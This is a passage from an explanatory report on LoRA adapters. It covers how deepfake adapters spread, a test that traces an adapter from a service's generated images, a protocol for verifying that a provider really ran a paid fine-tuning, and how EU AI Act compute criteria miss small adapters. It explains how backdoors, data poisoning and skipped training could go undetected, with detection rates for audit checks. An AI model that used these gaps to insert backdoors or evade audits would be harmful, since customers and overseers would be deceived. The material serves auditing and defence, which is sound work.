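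Storing an adapter separately gives an operator control over it but also makes it easy to share. A website can delete the file but not the copies people have already downloaded, and the developer of an open base model cannot detach an adapter on someone else's computer. Uploads were fairly concentrated, though. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975 of them. Hawkins and colleagues therefore suggest banning persistent uploaders as well as deleting models.

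### Tracing an adapter from its images

When an adapter runs behind a paid service, an auditor may see only the generated images. The operator might claim that the service uses an ordinary open model, to avoid blame for illegal output, or that it uses an independent model, to avoid the open model's licence terms. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for both claims.

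Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of all possible images. A realistic image can change slightly in only a limited number of independent directions and remain realistic. This number is its local intrinsic dimension. The auditor asks the service for many images from the same prompt, estimates the dimension around each, and uses a histogram of the values as the model's signature. A statistical test then compares this signature with the base model's using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the contents of one histogram would have to move to produce the other.

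The researchers tested this on five LoRA adapters and five unrelated models. The AUC was 0.855 for separating the base model and its adaptations from unrelated models, and 1.000 for separating the unmodified base from its adaptations. An AUC of 1.000 means that some threshold would have separated these models perfectly, but the threshold the researchers used made a few errors, giving an F1 score of 0.943 (1 would mean no errors).

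These figures come from so few models that they are only a first indication of what is possible. To test for an adapter, the auditor also needs examples of the suspicious output in order to write a prompt that brings out what the adapter changed. Cheung and colleagues assumed that the operator used the standard LoRA procedure and did not try to evade detection. They found that results depended somewhat on how strongly the adapter was applied. A positive result indicates that the service has altered the base model, but does not identify the adapter or who made it.

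### Verifying that a provider ran the training

Customers who fine-tune a proprietary model usually never receive the weights. They cannot check a hash, compute a weight difference or confirm that the provider did the training they paid for. A dishonest provider could skip some of the training, start from a cheaper model or add a backdoor. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, propose a way to check while keeping the weights secret:

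1. The provider publishes a hash of the base model before agreeing any contract, and the customer computes a hash of the training data.
2. During training, the provider divides the work into blocks, for example four layers over eight steps. It saves the activations, gradients and weights at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer.
3. After training, the customer chooses some of the blocks at random.
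4. A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that the provider cannot secretly alter, recomputes those blocks and compares the results with the saved values.

Each block starts with the values from the end of the previous one, so the blocks form a chain back to the published base model and the customer's own data. The provider has to commit to its records before it knows which blocks the customer will check.

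| Model and training | Added training time | Records stored for 2,048 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 21% | 146 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 16–17% | 115–118 GB |
| Qwen3-14B, full fine-tuning | 17% | 206 GB |
| Qwen3-14B, LoRA | 13–14% | 151–152 GB |

LoRA reduces the extra time because the provider does not have to hash large weight matrices repeatedly. It saves less storage than an adapter's small size might suggest, since most of the records are activations and gradients, which are as large as in full fine-tuning. The full fine-tuning figures are for a simple optimiser. With a version of Adam, the extra time for Llama rose from 21% to 33%. The increase should be smaller with LoRA because Adam keeps averages for far fewer weights.

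If the provider falsifies k blocks and the customer checks a fraction π of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

A provider that skips a quarter of the training steps falsifies many blocks, so checking 5% of the blocks detects the skipping 87.3% of the time. A provider that poisons 10% of the examples might need to falsify only two blocks, and checking 20% of blocks at random catches this 35.9% of the time. The poison has to enter through the blocks that receive the training data, so checking half as many blocks, all chosen from that group, raises the detection rate to 97.8%. Checking half of all blocks detects tampering with a tenth of the weights at a single step only 50% of the time.

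The method can also verify that the provider later runs the right model for the customer's requests. For the two language models, this adds 4 to 15% to response time. Jin and colleagues recommend using 32-bit numbers for verification because rounding errors in the usual 16-bit format are large enough to hide deliberate changes.

A successful check shows that the agreed training ran on the agreed data, starting from the published base model. The trained model may still behave badly, because the check would not detect harmful examples in the customer's dataset or a backdoor that was already in the base model when the provider published its hash.

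### Modified models under EU rules

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting how they trained them. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model may become a provider too. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

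An adapter is very unlikely to reach that level. LoRA needs about two thirds as much computation per token as full training, so the adapter would have to train on about half as many tokens as were used to pretrain the base model. In the longest LoRA runs of Biderman and colleagues, the adapter trained on 20 billion tokens, and the base model, Llama 2, had been pretrained on two trillion. Those runs used about 0.7% as much computation as pretraining.

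If the modifier cannot find out how much computation was used to train the original model, the guidelines instead use a third of a fixed threshold. That threshold is 10²³ operations for general-purpose models without systemic risk. Training a LoRA adapter on an eight-billion-parameter model takes roughly 32 billion operations per token, so it would reach a third of the threshold after about a trillion tokens.

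The criterion therefore misses small adapters with large effects. The rank-1 adapter that Turner and colleagues used to make a 14-billion-parameter model give harmful answers falls far below the threshold, as would a deepfake adapter that takes 15 minutes to train. Computation is easy to measure, and using it as the criterion spares thousands of small developers from paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how much an adapter changes a model's behaviour. The broader test of a significant change could in principle cover such an adapter, but applying it would require evidence of what the adapter does. Other laws can also apply to the adapter's use. Hawkins and colleagues note that the UK's Online Safety Act prohibits sharing deepfakes, but critics object that it does not cover making them.
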